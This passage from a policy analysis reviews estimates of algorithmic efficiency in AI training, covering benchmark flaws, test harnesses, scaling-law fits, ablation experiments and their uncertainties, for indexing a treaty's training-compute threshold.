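| Image recognition, AlexNet's level | Hernandez and Brown | Training compute | 16 months | 1.7 |
| Image recognition, fitted curve | Erdil and Besiroglu | Training compute | 9 months | 2.5 |
| Text prediction | Ho and colleagues (2024) | Training compute | 8 months | 2.8 |
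| Machine translation | Hernandez and Brown | Training compute | 6 months | 4 |

If each rate held for five years, an index based on AlexNet-level performance would lower a threshold of 10^24 FLOP to 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP, and one based on translation would lower it to about 10^21 FLOP.

The table doesn't show that progress differs this much between fields. The two rates for image recognition describe the same task, and Erdil and Besiroglu attribute part of the gap to AlexNet's low accuracy. Their 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 25 months, wide enough to include every other row. The translation figure comes from comparing two systems, three years apart. Hernandez and Brown also found an eightfold efficiency gain in a year for the board game Go and a fivefold gain in two months for the video game Dota. They caution against comparing these rates with the others because, in each case, one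 research group had largely improved on its own earlier system.

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) measured how much practice a reinforcement learning system needs to reach a given score. The amount halved every 10 to 18 months on Atari video games. On simulated control tasks, it halved every 5 to 24 months when systems received exact data from the simulator, and every 4 to 9 months when they worked from images. These figures can't go into a compute index because a developer can reduce the practice needed by using a larger network or by training on each example several times, and both take more FLOP.

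All four studies predate reasoning models, and none measures coding, biology or cyber-attacks, which matter more to a treaty than photographs or Atari games. The tasks may also overstate the trend in efficiency. Hernandez and Brown chose fields with heavy investment and widely recognised progress, and they warn that the same techniques might bring only small gains elsewhere, such as in some kinds of reasoning. The panel therefore can't assume that a rate from one field holds in another.

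### Errors and test conditions

Even widely used benchmarks contain many faulty questions. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes OpenAI's review of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% of the 138, the automatic checks required specific implementation details and so rejected working solutions.

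OpenAI picked these problems because o3 struggled with them, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. Still, the flawed problems make up at least 16% of the full 500. If a treaty had set its reference level at 90%, models could hardly have reached it without having seen the answers. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise* that about 30% of its tasks were also broken.

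A faulty question usually lowers the scores of old and new models alike, so it does limited damage to an index that compares them. Correcting the test while the treaty is in force can do more damage, because scores jump and a small new model may seem to have reached the reference level through better training. The panel would need to retest the older models on the corrected version, so it should secure lasting access to them before their developers retire them.

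Test conditions can matter as much as the questions. In their paper on the stitching model, Ho and colleagues warn that scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the computation allowed per task and the harness, the software that presents tasks to a model and returns its answers. Suppose a model scores 60% with a plain harness and 95% with one that helps it keep track of its earlier steps. If the reference level is 80%, the model reaches it only with the second harness, even though its training compute is the same in both tests.

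The panel therefore has to test all models with the same harness, in addition to limiting the FLOP per task as the draft definition does. When a better harness appears, the panel should use it to retest the models from the starting date as well as the new ones, so that it doesn't mistake the effect of the harness for a gain in training efficiency.

### Designing the task set

A frozen task set keeps the reference level constant, and it loses little when the best models reach the maximum score. Leaked questions are a greater danger, because developers may train on them unintentionally, and a small model can then reach the reference level by memorising answers. The panel should replace questions gradually and run every new one on old models too, so that old and new models can be compared on the same questions. In the four-axis index, by contrast, nobody has run the leading models on the older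 tests that define the question-answering axis, so their positions on that axis depend on assumptions.

Replacement questions should be close to the reference level in difficulty. Epoch AI observes that benchmarks with steep curves saturate quickly, while those with shallow curves distinguish models over a wider range. Steep benchmarks are better for testing whether a model has reached a fixed level. A few shallow ones would help link the set to its successors.

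The treaty would also change the incentives to manipulate scores. Companies now gain from high scores, but under an indexed cap, a developer that wants the threshold to stay high would gain from hiding how well a small model performs. A state that wants a lower threshold could train a small model on the test questions and present it as a breakthrough in efficiency. Keeping the questions secret would largely prevent training on them, but it would not stop developers from hiding performance. To prevent that, the panel would need access to models and training records.

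Secrecy also has drawbacks. Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept results from a test that only the other has seen, and judging by audits of coding benchmarks, unreviewed questions will probably contain many errors. As a reasonable compromise, experts from both sides could write and check the questions together, keep them secret while they are in use, and publish most of them once they are retired. Detailed questions about biological weapons would have to stay secret because the questions themselves could be dangerous.

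Those questions also need to test more than knowledge. On WMDP Biology, a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, the best model in the four-axis study scored 87.5%, while experts in the field scored 60.5%. The study attributes results like this to models' breadth of recall, which is different from doing science. Practical tasks would be more informative, though slower and more expensive to run.

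Finally, the parties have to decide whether to set one threshold or several. Separate thresholds for coding, biology and other fields would follow the evidence most closely, but a general-purpose model trains on all of these fields in a single run, so inspectors couldn't tell which limit applied. Separate limits would work only for specialised models, such as those trained mainly on biological data.

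For general models, the panel could measure efficiency in each dangerous field and derive one threshold from the results. If efficiency in three fields grew by factors of 2, 3 and 6 a year, using their geometric mean of 3.3 would lower a threshold of 10^24 FLOP to 9.2 × 10^22 after two years. In the fastest field, a run of that size would match a run of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP using methods from the starting date, over three times the original limit. Using the fastest field's factor instead would lower the threshold to 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP and keep runs in all three fields from exceeding the equivalent of the original limit.

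However, the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high. If the true factor were 3 in every field and each estimate were typically off by 30%, the highest of three estimates would be about 3.9. Adding fields increases this error and gives each party more opportunities to propose a field that suits it. A short list of fields, with enough tasks in each for a precise estimate, would serve a treaty better than broad coverage. The list might include cyber-attacks, biology and AI research.

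## Estimating efficiency from published models

Once a definition and a set of tasks are chosen, the cheapest way to estimate algorithmic efficiency is to use existing models. A researcher needs each model's training compute, performance and release date. With enough models, the researcher can see how the compute needed for a given level of performance falls over time. Anson Ho's 2026 review for Epoch AI lists four studies that have tried this for language models. Their central estimates are that efficiency grows by factors of 3, 3, 6 and 16 a year, and the error bars in his chart run from about 1.1 to 300.

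Some of these studies fit an equation that relates compute, performance and time. Others pick a level of performance and draw a line through the models that reached it with the least compute.

### Adding time to a scaling law

In the 2024 study behind the MIRI draft's factor of 3, Ho and colleagues started from an established scaling law that predicts a model's error, L, from its number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens in its training data, D:

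L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the error that remains however large the model gets. The two fractions shrink as the model and its data grow. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from results. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations.

To let methods improve over time, Ho and colleagues multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the publication date:

effective N = N × e^(n × t), effective D = D × e^(d × t)

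Here t is the number of years since a reference date. When n and d are positive, a later model performs as if it were larger and had been trained on more text. Because compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at a rate of n + d, and the compute needed for a given error halves every ln 2 / (n + d) years. If n + d is 1.04, for example, the halving time is eight months.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" draws on results for over 400 models from about 200 papers, plus the researchers' own tests of 25 models. Around 231 models had all the necessary data. The researchers then kept no more than three per paper, so that small variations on one design wouldn't count as independent evidence. They tried about 90 versions of the equation. For each version, they left out one model, fitted the equation to the rest, checked how well it predicted the missing result, and repeated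 this for every model. In the version they chose, each text collection has its own constants A and B, but the rates of progress are the same for all. This version accounts for about 91% of the variation in the left-out results.

The data are not enough to determine whether developers got better at using parameters or at using text. Fits with a higher estimate for one rate of improvement have a lower estimate for the other, and neither rate is clearly different from zero. The sum of the two rates is much steadier, and it is all that a compute index requires.

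Some of the study's own checks point to slower progress. In an appendix to the later version, Ho and colleagues looked directly at models that matched the prediction error of two older ones, Megatron-LM and ALiBi. The compute needed halved every 11.7 months for Megatron-LM's error and every 16.6 months for ALiBi's, or factors of 2.0 and 1.7 a year. The fitted trend also implies a gain of about 22,000 times between 2014 and 2023, but the data don't show a gain of even 10,000 times. Ho and colleagues point out that early researchers probably never trained language models with enough compute for such a large gain to be visible.

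Differences in testing also affect published scores. A year of progress lowers perplexity, the study's measure of prediction error, by around 10%. Preparing the test text differently has changed perplexity by as much, and switching from whole words to word fragments cut it by 30% in one older model. Ho and colleagues think the measured gains are too large for such differences to explain. Still, a technical panel that relied on published scores would have to find out how each research group ran its test.

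### Two error ranges for one study

Two versions of this study give different error ranges. The abstract of the first version gives a halving time of about eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The abstract of the version Ho and colleagues later published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, also gives about eight months, but with a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. The wider interval looks odd, because lowering the confidence level should make an interval narrower.

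The two abstracts draw on different calculations, as the fuller results show.

| Version | Equations used | Halving time in months | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Preferred one only | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) |
| First | Ten best fits pooled | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 2.9 (1.6 to 256) |
| NeurIPS | Preferred one only | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) | 3.9 (2.1 to 12) |
| NeurIPS | Different equations pooled | 7.5 (1.7 to 22.5) | 3.0 (1.4 to 133) |

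The range in the first abstract came from the preferred equation and assumes that equation is right, while the range in the second came from the pooled results and includes the uncertainty about which equation to use. In the appendix to the NeurIPS version, Ho and colleagues explain that they had also corrected errors in the data, which changed the results but left them well within the earlier ranges. They changed the pooling method too. Each of the ten best fits combined an equation with a fitting setting, so the same equation could appear more than once. The new method better represents the disagreement between equations.

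They also warn readers to be sceptical of the shortest halving times in these ranges. A halving time of 1.7 months would mean that training a model to the same performance takes 133 times less compute after a year.

The confidence level of the pooled range is uncertain. The NeurIPS abstract calls the range a 90% interval, while the results section of the same paper calls it a 95% interval. Ho's review for Epoch AI lists the estimate as a factor of 3 a year with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64, equivalent to halving times of 22 and 2 months. The discrepancy hardly matters to a researcher, but a treaty clause that refers to "the lower end of the panel's range" would need to specify the confidence level and whether the range includes uncertainty about which equation to use.

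### Three families of Llama models

In the 2025 paper that puts benchmarks on a common scale, Ho and colleagues used their capability scores to estimate efficiency. They assumed that capability, C, rises in a straight line with the natural logarithm of training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

The slope k measures how much capability extra compute brings, and b measures how good the training method is, so algorithmic progress is a rise in b.

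To find k, the researchers needed models that differ in compute but not in method. Only three families offered enough data: Meta's openly released Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The average slope was 0.168, which they used as k to calculate b for other models. Among those that set new records for capability, excluding distilled models, b rose by 0.297 units a year.

The last step converts this rise into compute. To gain 0.297 units from compute alone, a developer would have to raise ln F by 0.297 / 0.168 = 1.77, which means multiplying compute by e^1.77, or 5.9. Ho and colleagues round this to 6.

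The result depends heavily on which family supplies k.

| Family | k | Yearly rise in b | Published annual factor (95% interval) | Factor recomputed from the rounded k and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 (1 to 10) | 3.7 |
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 (2 to 10) | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 (7 to 50) | 28 |

The published figure for Llama 3.1 is lower than the one calculated from the rounded inputs. When the slope is this low, changing k by 0.005 moves the result by several points, so rounding may explain much of the difference.

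The slope, k, has such a large effect because the calculation uses it twice. The values in the table imply that the record-setting models gained about 0.6 units of capability a year while their compute grew nearly sixfold. If k is 0.20, the extra compute accounts for 0.35 units, which leaves 0.26 for better methods. If k is 0.12, it accounts for only 0.21 and leaves 0.40. The calculation then uses k again to convert the gain from better methods into an equivalent increase in compute. When k is low, extra compute adds little capability, so matching that gain would take far more compute.

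Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result than of the others, but they found no strong reason to exclude it. As far as they know, Meta did not distil the smaller models in that family. Their overall range of 1 to 50 includes all three families.

They also tried other ways to get from the same scores to a rate:

- When they included distilled models, which also let them add Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, the estimate was about 5.
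- When they calculated k from all models with known compute instead of from families, it was 2.7, with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 6.5.
- When they fitted compute and release date together in a single regression, it was about 20, with an interval of 7 to 40.
- When they followed the models with the highest b at each date, instead of the most capable ones, it was about 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

Of these figures, 9 is probably the closest match to the definition proposed above for a treaty annex. The most efficient models determine the least compute needed to reach a fixed level, whether or not they set records. The match isn't exact because the estimate leaves out distilled models, which the annex would include.

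All these versions assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which uses training experiments, suggests that a decade of progress might amount to only a 20-fold gain at 10^16 FLOP, compared with the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 study.

### Lines through the cheapest models

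Aaron Scher estimated catch-up progress in 2025 using compute estimates from Epoch AI's database and scores from the Intelligence Index, then an average of ten benchmarks, published by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis. For each of several scores, he selected the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. He then plotted the logarithm of their compute against their release dates and fitted a straight line, whose slope gives the annual factor at that score. This method needs neither a scaling law nor a value for k.

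The slopes varied enormously. The factor was about 9 a year at a score of 20, about 210 at 25, about 30,000 at 45 and 2 at 50. The median was 16. Scher also took a weighted average of the logarithms, which gave a factor of 57 that he rounded to 60. He chose the weights himself, giving more weight to scores with more data. Without the line at 45, the same weights give about 25.

He checked the result against two models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored higher with 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, an 11-fold reduction, equivalent to about 47-fold per year. The newer model is a reasoning model and generated about seven times as much text during the test. It probably still used less compute on the test, because it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, compared with 72 billion for the older model. A limit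 on FLOP per task, as in the draft annex, would not have disqualified it.

One critic argued that the high figures came from catching up with Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher removed both models, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew the claim that these models drove the result, but still thought the average had changed a lot for the removal of two models.

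Other weaknesses also push the estimate up. GPT-4 is the first model in the data to pass scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20, but weaker models trained with less compute had probably passed some of them earlier, so the lines at those scores start too high. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level first and with less compute, but Scher left it out because it had no good compute estimate. Newer models may also have trained on material that resembles the tests.

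Errors in compute estimates matter more here than in a fitted equation, because the method selects the lowest values. An early version of the analysis produced a factor of about 200, largely because the database listed far too little compute for a couple of models. In a treaty index based on the least compute used, a single underestimate would likewise lower the threshold for everyone, so the panel should verify the compute of any model that sets a new minimum before including it in the index.

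The result also depends on the chosen level of performance. In image recognition, that choice can change the estimated pace of progress about tenfold, according to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*. Fitting an equation avoids the choice. But as *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out, fitting one requires a lot of data and relies on an assumed form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

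Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper had used nearly the same method to check its main result. They grouped models into narrow bands of capability and found yearly reductions between 2-fold and 400-fold, with a median of around 10-fold. They put this check in an appendix because they thought it had too little data. Scher replied that it uses more models than the main estimate, whose most important number depends on 12 Llama models. Both points seem fair, since the check has more data overall but only 6 to 12 models in each band.

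Taking other evidence into account alongside his figures of 16 and 60, Scher estimates catch-up progress at about 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. He also made a testable forecast based on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which was released in September 2025 and scored 65.9 after training on about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. He predicted that a year later some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold reduction. The critic who had called the method unreliable predicted 3 × 10^23, a reduction of about 13-fold. Despite disagreeing over statistics, the two made similar predictions, and both expected a far larger reduction than the threefold one in the MIRI draft.

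The date of the forecast has passed, but checking it requires the 2025 version of the index, and Scher expected the index's mix of benchmarks to change. A treaty that relied on a commercial index would have the same problem every time the publisher revised the index.

### What prices can add

Companies publish the price of using their models far more often than how much compute they used to train them. Scher found prices for 139 models that scored at least 5 on the index, but usable estimates of training compute for only 80. This makes it tempting to use prices as a substitute for training compute.

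The price of a given level of AI capability falls very quickly. OpenAI has called a 40-fold yearly drop a reasonable estimate. Epoch AI found 9-fold, 40-fold and 900-fold yearly drops at three levels of capability, and Scher calculated a median of 37-fold and a weighted average of 82-fold. But most such figures refer to the price per token. Reasoning models produce many more tokens to answer the same question, so the cost of an answer can fall much more slowly than the price per token.

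*The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach and colleagues, corrects for this by using the cost of running a whole benchmark. Their factor of 3 agrees with the 2024 estimate for training compute largely by coincidence. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one for longer, which does not reduce training compute.

Prices also reflect profit margins, subsidies and competition. Gundlach and colleagues used open models to limit this effect, because several firms can offer the same open model and undercut each other. Under a treaty, a government could influence the index by telling its companies what to charge. The panel could watch prices for signs of an unreported jump in efficiency, but it shouldn't use them to calculate a threshold.

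### Compute and methods improve together

The equation from 2024 assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Some clearly have better ones, and companies choose how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small trials. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this can make the estimate too high or too low.

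Suppose the companies with the most training data also have the best engineers. Their models do well for both reasons, but the equation attributes the whole advantage to data. It therefore attributes too little to progress over time, and the estimate is too low. The opposite can happen if a company with excellent methods already leads the market and sees no need to gather more data, while a weaker rival makes up for poor methods with scale. Data then looks less useful than it is, and the estimate is too high. The critic of Scher's estimate suspected essentially this of Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3.

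Whitfill proved the direction of the bias, under mild assumptions, for a simplified equation that includes only data. To test its size, he took the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study, simulated results in which data efficiency grew by 45% a year, and applied the standard method. The estimated growth was only 16.5% a year when the correlation between better methods and larger datasets was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He cautions that the exact size of the bias depends on how much he assumed companies differ.

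He also found a hint that the real estimate is too high. In experiments that keep the method fixed, β, the exponent for data, is about 0.37, while the 2024 study found about 0.04. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, so an exponent nine times too small makes the rate about nine times too large. If that correction applied to the whole estimate, the halving time would be six years instead of eight months, and the annual factor would be about 1.13 instead of 3, so a threshold would hardly need indexing.

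Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the studies differ in many other ways. Ho and colleagues have another explanation for the gap. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, and over that range, curves with different exponents look much alike. A ninefold correction also fits badly with the direct comparisons. If efficiency grew by only 13% a year, models that matched Megatron-LM should not have needed half the compute after a year. Even so, in his review for Epoch AI, Ho describes the criticism as potentially devastating for his own paper.

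The 2025 study avoids part of the problem by estimating k within model families, where the method stays the same. When Ho and colleagues used all models instead, k rose from 0.168 to 0.22, probably because newer models had both more compute and better methods. However, the within-family estimate depends on 12 models from one company.

This bias matters less for an index that follows the draft annex. It only compares the least compute used to reach a chosen capability level at two dates, so it doesn't have to separate the effect of compute from the effect of methods. But if the first developer to reach that level was inefficient, the index would show a large gain as soon as a competent one followed. The parties can reduce this risk by choosing a level that several developers had reached well before the starting date.

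### Few models and missing compute figures

Trends based on a handful of models can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. Ho and colleagues note that a careless analysis would extrapolate this to a yearly efficiency gain of 5^12, or over 200 million times. Scher's trend lines at scores of 50 and above each connect only two models.

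Sparse data also make it hard to tell whether progress has sped up. In the first version of the 2024 study, Ho and colleagues split their data at different years and compared the halving times before and after. Progress looked much faster after 2017 than before, but the difference was usually small when they split the data at other years. They found no strong evidence of a drastic acceleration, though they might have missed a weaker one. Their data end in 2023, when Scher's begin, so a factor of 3 for the earlier period and 16 for the later one could both be right.

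Many of the best models are missing because their developers don't disclose training compute. Scher's compute figures generally cover only pre-training, although his scores include the benefits of post-training. He thinks post-training added less than 10% to the compute for most of the models he used, with Grok 4 as an exception. The draft annex counts both stages, so as developers use more compute for post-training, estimates like his will increasingly overstate the efficiency gain as the annex defines it.

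A treaty could fix much of this for new models, because monitoring like that in the MIRI draft would give the panel compute figures that no researcher has today. The panel would still need records for the older models that define the starting point, and companies may be reluctant to share them.

Ho's own best guess in the review for Epoch AI is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. This estimate includes post-training, and he admits it might change from day to day. As a simple check, he compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI that used about the same training compute and does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This comparison suggests a factor of 2 to 5.

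Much of the gap between 3 and 60 would disappear if researchers used the same definition and the same models. The parties can negotiate a definition and require disclosure to get better data. Statistical disputes are harder to settle this way, because compute will probably also increase as methods improve in the next set of models. Whitfill recommends either experiments or a search for events that change a company's compute but not its methods, such as, perhaps, a late delivery of chips. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also argue for experiments.

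| Estimate | Annual factor | Definition | Data | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 (1.5 to 64) | Compute for a given prediction error, pre-training only | Over 200 models, 2012 to 2023 | Assumes equal methods at each date; about 1.1 if Whitfill's rough correction holds |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 (1 to 50) | Compute for a given capability score, without distilled models; 9 if the most efficient models set the trend | 12 Llama models for the effect of compute | 4 to 20, depending on the family |
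| Scher (2025) | 16 or 57 (2 to 200 with other evidence) | Least compute for a given benchmark average, with distilled models | 80 models, 2023 to 2025; 44 instead of 57 without two of them | 16 by the median, 57 by the weighted average |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | 3 | Cost of use for a given benchmark score | Prices of open models | 5 to 10 before the restriction to open models and the deduction for cheaper hardware |

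## Estimating efficiency by retraining old and new methods

A research team can avoid the bias that Whitfill found in studies of published models by training its own models with an old and a new method. It uses the same text and the same amounts of compute for both, then compares how much compute each method needs to reach the same result. In experiments of this kind, efficiency was estimated to improve by a factor of about 1.6 to 2.2 a year, below almost every central estimate from published models. But the experiments used very small models, and their results suggest that some gains grow with compute, so a treaty would have to specify the scale at which its technical panel measures efficiency.

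### Compute-equivalent gain

If an older method needs 10^22 FLOP to reach a given prediction error and a newer one needs 2.5 × 10^21, the newer method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4. This factor can differ between small and large runs. Ho and colleagues point out in an appendix to their 2025 paper that if better methods raise k, the capability that extra compute brings, a large run gains more than a small one.

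*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT) therefore defines the gain as a function of compute, f(C). A model trained with the old method on C FLOP performs as well as one trained with the new method on C / f(C) FLOP. For example, f(C) could be 2 × (C / 10^20)^0.2.

| FLOP with the old method, C | Gain, f(C) | FLOP with the new method, C / f(C) |
|---|---|---|
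| 10^20 | 2 | 5 × 10^19 |
| 10^22 | 5 | 2 × 10^21 |
| 10^24 | 12.6 | 7.9 × 10^22 |

The last column also serves as the indexing rule. If a treaty's threshold starts at 10^24 FLOP, it has to fall to 7.9 × 10^22 FLOP to hold capability constant. A panel that tested both methods only at 10^20 FLOP would find a gain of 2 and lower the threshold to 5 × 10^23 FLOP. A run of that size with the new method would match a run of 10^25 FLOP with the old one, which is ten times the original limit.

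A treaty with several thresholds would need a separate factor for each. In this example, the MIRI draft's approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP would fall fivefold while its ban threshold would fall 12.6-fold, so the range of monitored runs would shrink.

### Removing one component at a time

The MIT team ran an ablation experiment to find out where past gains came from. They trained a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, then replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error.

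| Newer component | Gain over the older version |
|---|---|
| Normalising (rescaling) the numbers before each processing step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, an optimiser, instead of the simpler SGD | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding, a way to represent the order of tokens | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | 1.17 |
| A simpler form of normalisation | 1.09 |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters | Under 1.05 |

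Multiplying such gains greatly overstates their joint effect. The team also built a 2017-style transformer by reverting four components at once. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured figure was only 1.33. When the comparison began from an LSTM, the leading type of language model before the transformer, multiplication predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. The team attributes the gap to how well a modern model's parts suit each other, which makes a single old part do more damage in a modern model than in an older one.

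The discrepancy is sometimes much smaller. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reports a 3.5-fold gain from combining three improvements in a small model, close to the 3.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate gains. A panel can't know in advance how large the discrepancy will be, so it should compare complete training recipes and use ablations only to explain the result.

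It should also be wary of gains that inventors report for their own methods. The MIT team found that these were generally much higher than the gains in later papers by other researchers, and higher than the team's own measurements.

### Gains that grow with compute

Ablations on a tiny model left most of the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 study unexplained, so the MIT team trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. An LSTM reads a text one token after another, while a transformer processes all the tokens in a passage together. The largest transformers had about 29 million parameters. For each design, the team fitted a curve through the lowest prediction error reached at each level of compute:

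prediction error = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

The constant 1.9 is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. The fits gave A = 86.2 and α = 0.093 for the modern transformer, and A = 39.7 and α = 0.067 for the LSTM. The transformer's larger α means that its error falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two errors equal and solving for the transformer's compute gives

f(C) ≈ C^0.28 / 4,200

where C is the LSTM's compute. The gain is about 7 at 10^16 FLOP, 26 at 10^18 and 1,200 at 10^24, though the last figure could be off by nearly a factor of two because the published exponents are rounded. Suppose a treaty had capped LSTMs at 10^24 FLOP before anyone invented the transformer. Tests at 10^16 FLOP would have lowered the cap to about 1.4 × 10^23, while holding capability constant would have required a cap of roughly 8 × 10^20.

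A second change with this property is in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule that put most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, a result known as Chinchilla scaling. The MIT team calculated the benefit of switching from the first rule to the second instead of measuring it in training runs. Its formula gives a gain of only 1.1x at 10^18 FLOP, but 7x at 10^23 and 18x at 10^24, so an experiment at 10^18 FLOP would have missed almost all of the improvement.

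The team extrapolated its results to the scale of large models in 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or a factor of 2.1 a year. (An earlier version of the paper gave 6,930.) The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain in logarithmic terms, which is a factor of about 1,270. Everything else contributes a factor of about 2.65.

That small remainder includes an assumed twofold gain from mixture of experts, a design that uses only a few specialised parts of the model for each token. The team took this figure from other studies and treated it as constant. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, cites two studies that estimated far larger gains, 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in the other. Both studies found that the gain rises with compute, and Forethought concludes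 that the MIT paper may even understate how much past progress depended on scale. The disagreement matters to a treaty because many current models, including DeepSeek-V3, use this design.

Gains can also shrink with scale. Sanderson and colleagues tested several changes in models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|
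| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention, which moves data more efficiently within the chip | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| These three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention, which compares fewer pairs of tokens | 0.52 | 0.96 |

They classify the first three changes as compute-independent because they help at both sizes, and the last two as compute-dependent because they harm the smaller model but barely harm the larger one. But the combined gain from the first three fell by nearly half when the model roughly doubled in size, so "independent" is too strong. A panel that measured this gain on the smaller model would have overstated it even for a model twice as large.

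The figures for the last two changes also look doubtful. In the larger model, both methods ended with a lower prediction error than the baseline, so by the study's definition their gains should be at least 1. FlashAttention cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320 but saved no FLOP, so the draft annex would exclude it.

Henry Josephson, a co-author of the study, estimates in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain so far. He still expects the smaller, compute-independent advances to make regulatory thresholds harder to set, because developers can find and use them with compute well below the limit.

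### Tuning and extrapolation

Every comparison depends on how well the researchers tuned each method. LSTM developers used to switch off random parts of the network during training, a technique called dropout that keeps a model from memorising a small dataset. When the MIT team turned dropout off, as developers of large transformers usually do, the prediction error of a 3.3-million-parameter LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. According to the team's fitted curve, getting the same improvement from compute alone would take about eight times as many operations, which is as large as the whole measured gain from LSTMs to modern transformers at that scale.

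This gives a treaty party an easy way to influence the result. A state could carelessly tune the old method to lower the threshold, or the new one to keep it high. Honest researchers also struggle to tune both methods equally well, because developers spent years finding good settings for transformers and published very little about scaling LSTMs. The MIT team concedes that better settings could narrow the gap or change how it grows with compute.

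Patel and Han, who retrained recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, had the same problem. Their estimate of 1.57 a year has a narrow error range of 1.49 to 1.65, but they expect the true uncertainty to be larger, at least for the recipes, because they could tune only the learning rate carefully. For the newest recipe, OLMo-2, they used settings its developers had published for small models, but they had to estimate the best learning rates for the older recipes themselves, which may have favoured OLMo-2.

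The estimated gain also depends on how the results are analyzed. The gain from the 2017-style transformer to the modern one is 1.33-fold when estimated from the fitted curves, but 2.7-fold when estimated by comparing individual training runs. The panel would have to agree on a procedure before anyone saw the data.

Extrapolation adds a much larger uncertainty. The exponents for LSTMs and transformers differ by 0.026. The MIT team calculated the total gain by 2023 if the true difference were 25% larger or smaller but the curves still matched the measurements at 10^16 FLOP. The gain would then be between 485-fold and 35,860-fold, or 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold a year. If the curves didn't have to match the measurements, the total could range from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The first range is more reasonable because it is consistent with the measurements.

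A difference in exponents too small to notice in the experiments could still matter at the amounts of training compute a treaty would limit. The 2017-style transformer has an exponent of 0.089, and the team treats the modern version's efficiency gain over it as roughly constant. But the two exponents differ by 0.004, and if that difference is real, the gain would about double between 10^16 and 10^24 FLOP.

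In his review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho describes the extrapolation as heroic because it draws conclusions about runs of 10^23 FLOP from experiments that used at most 10^18, and less than 10^17 for LSTMs. The way gains depend on scale could change with scale. He also notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by a few scale-dependent algorithms. Still, he gives the MIT results considerable weight and would like to see the experiments repeated with more compute.

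### Naming a reference algorithm and a compute level

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress can depend on the choice of reference algorithm, the older method that researchers compare newer ones against. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* demonstrates this with a series of modern transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers, because their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. The method itself never improves in this example. The 63% appears because each new model is larger, and the transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases with size.

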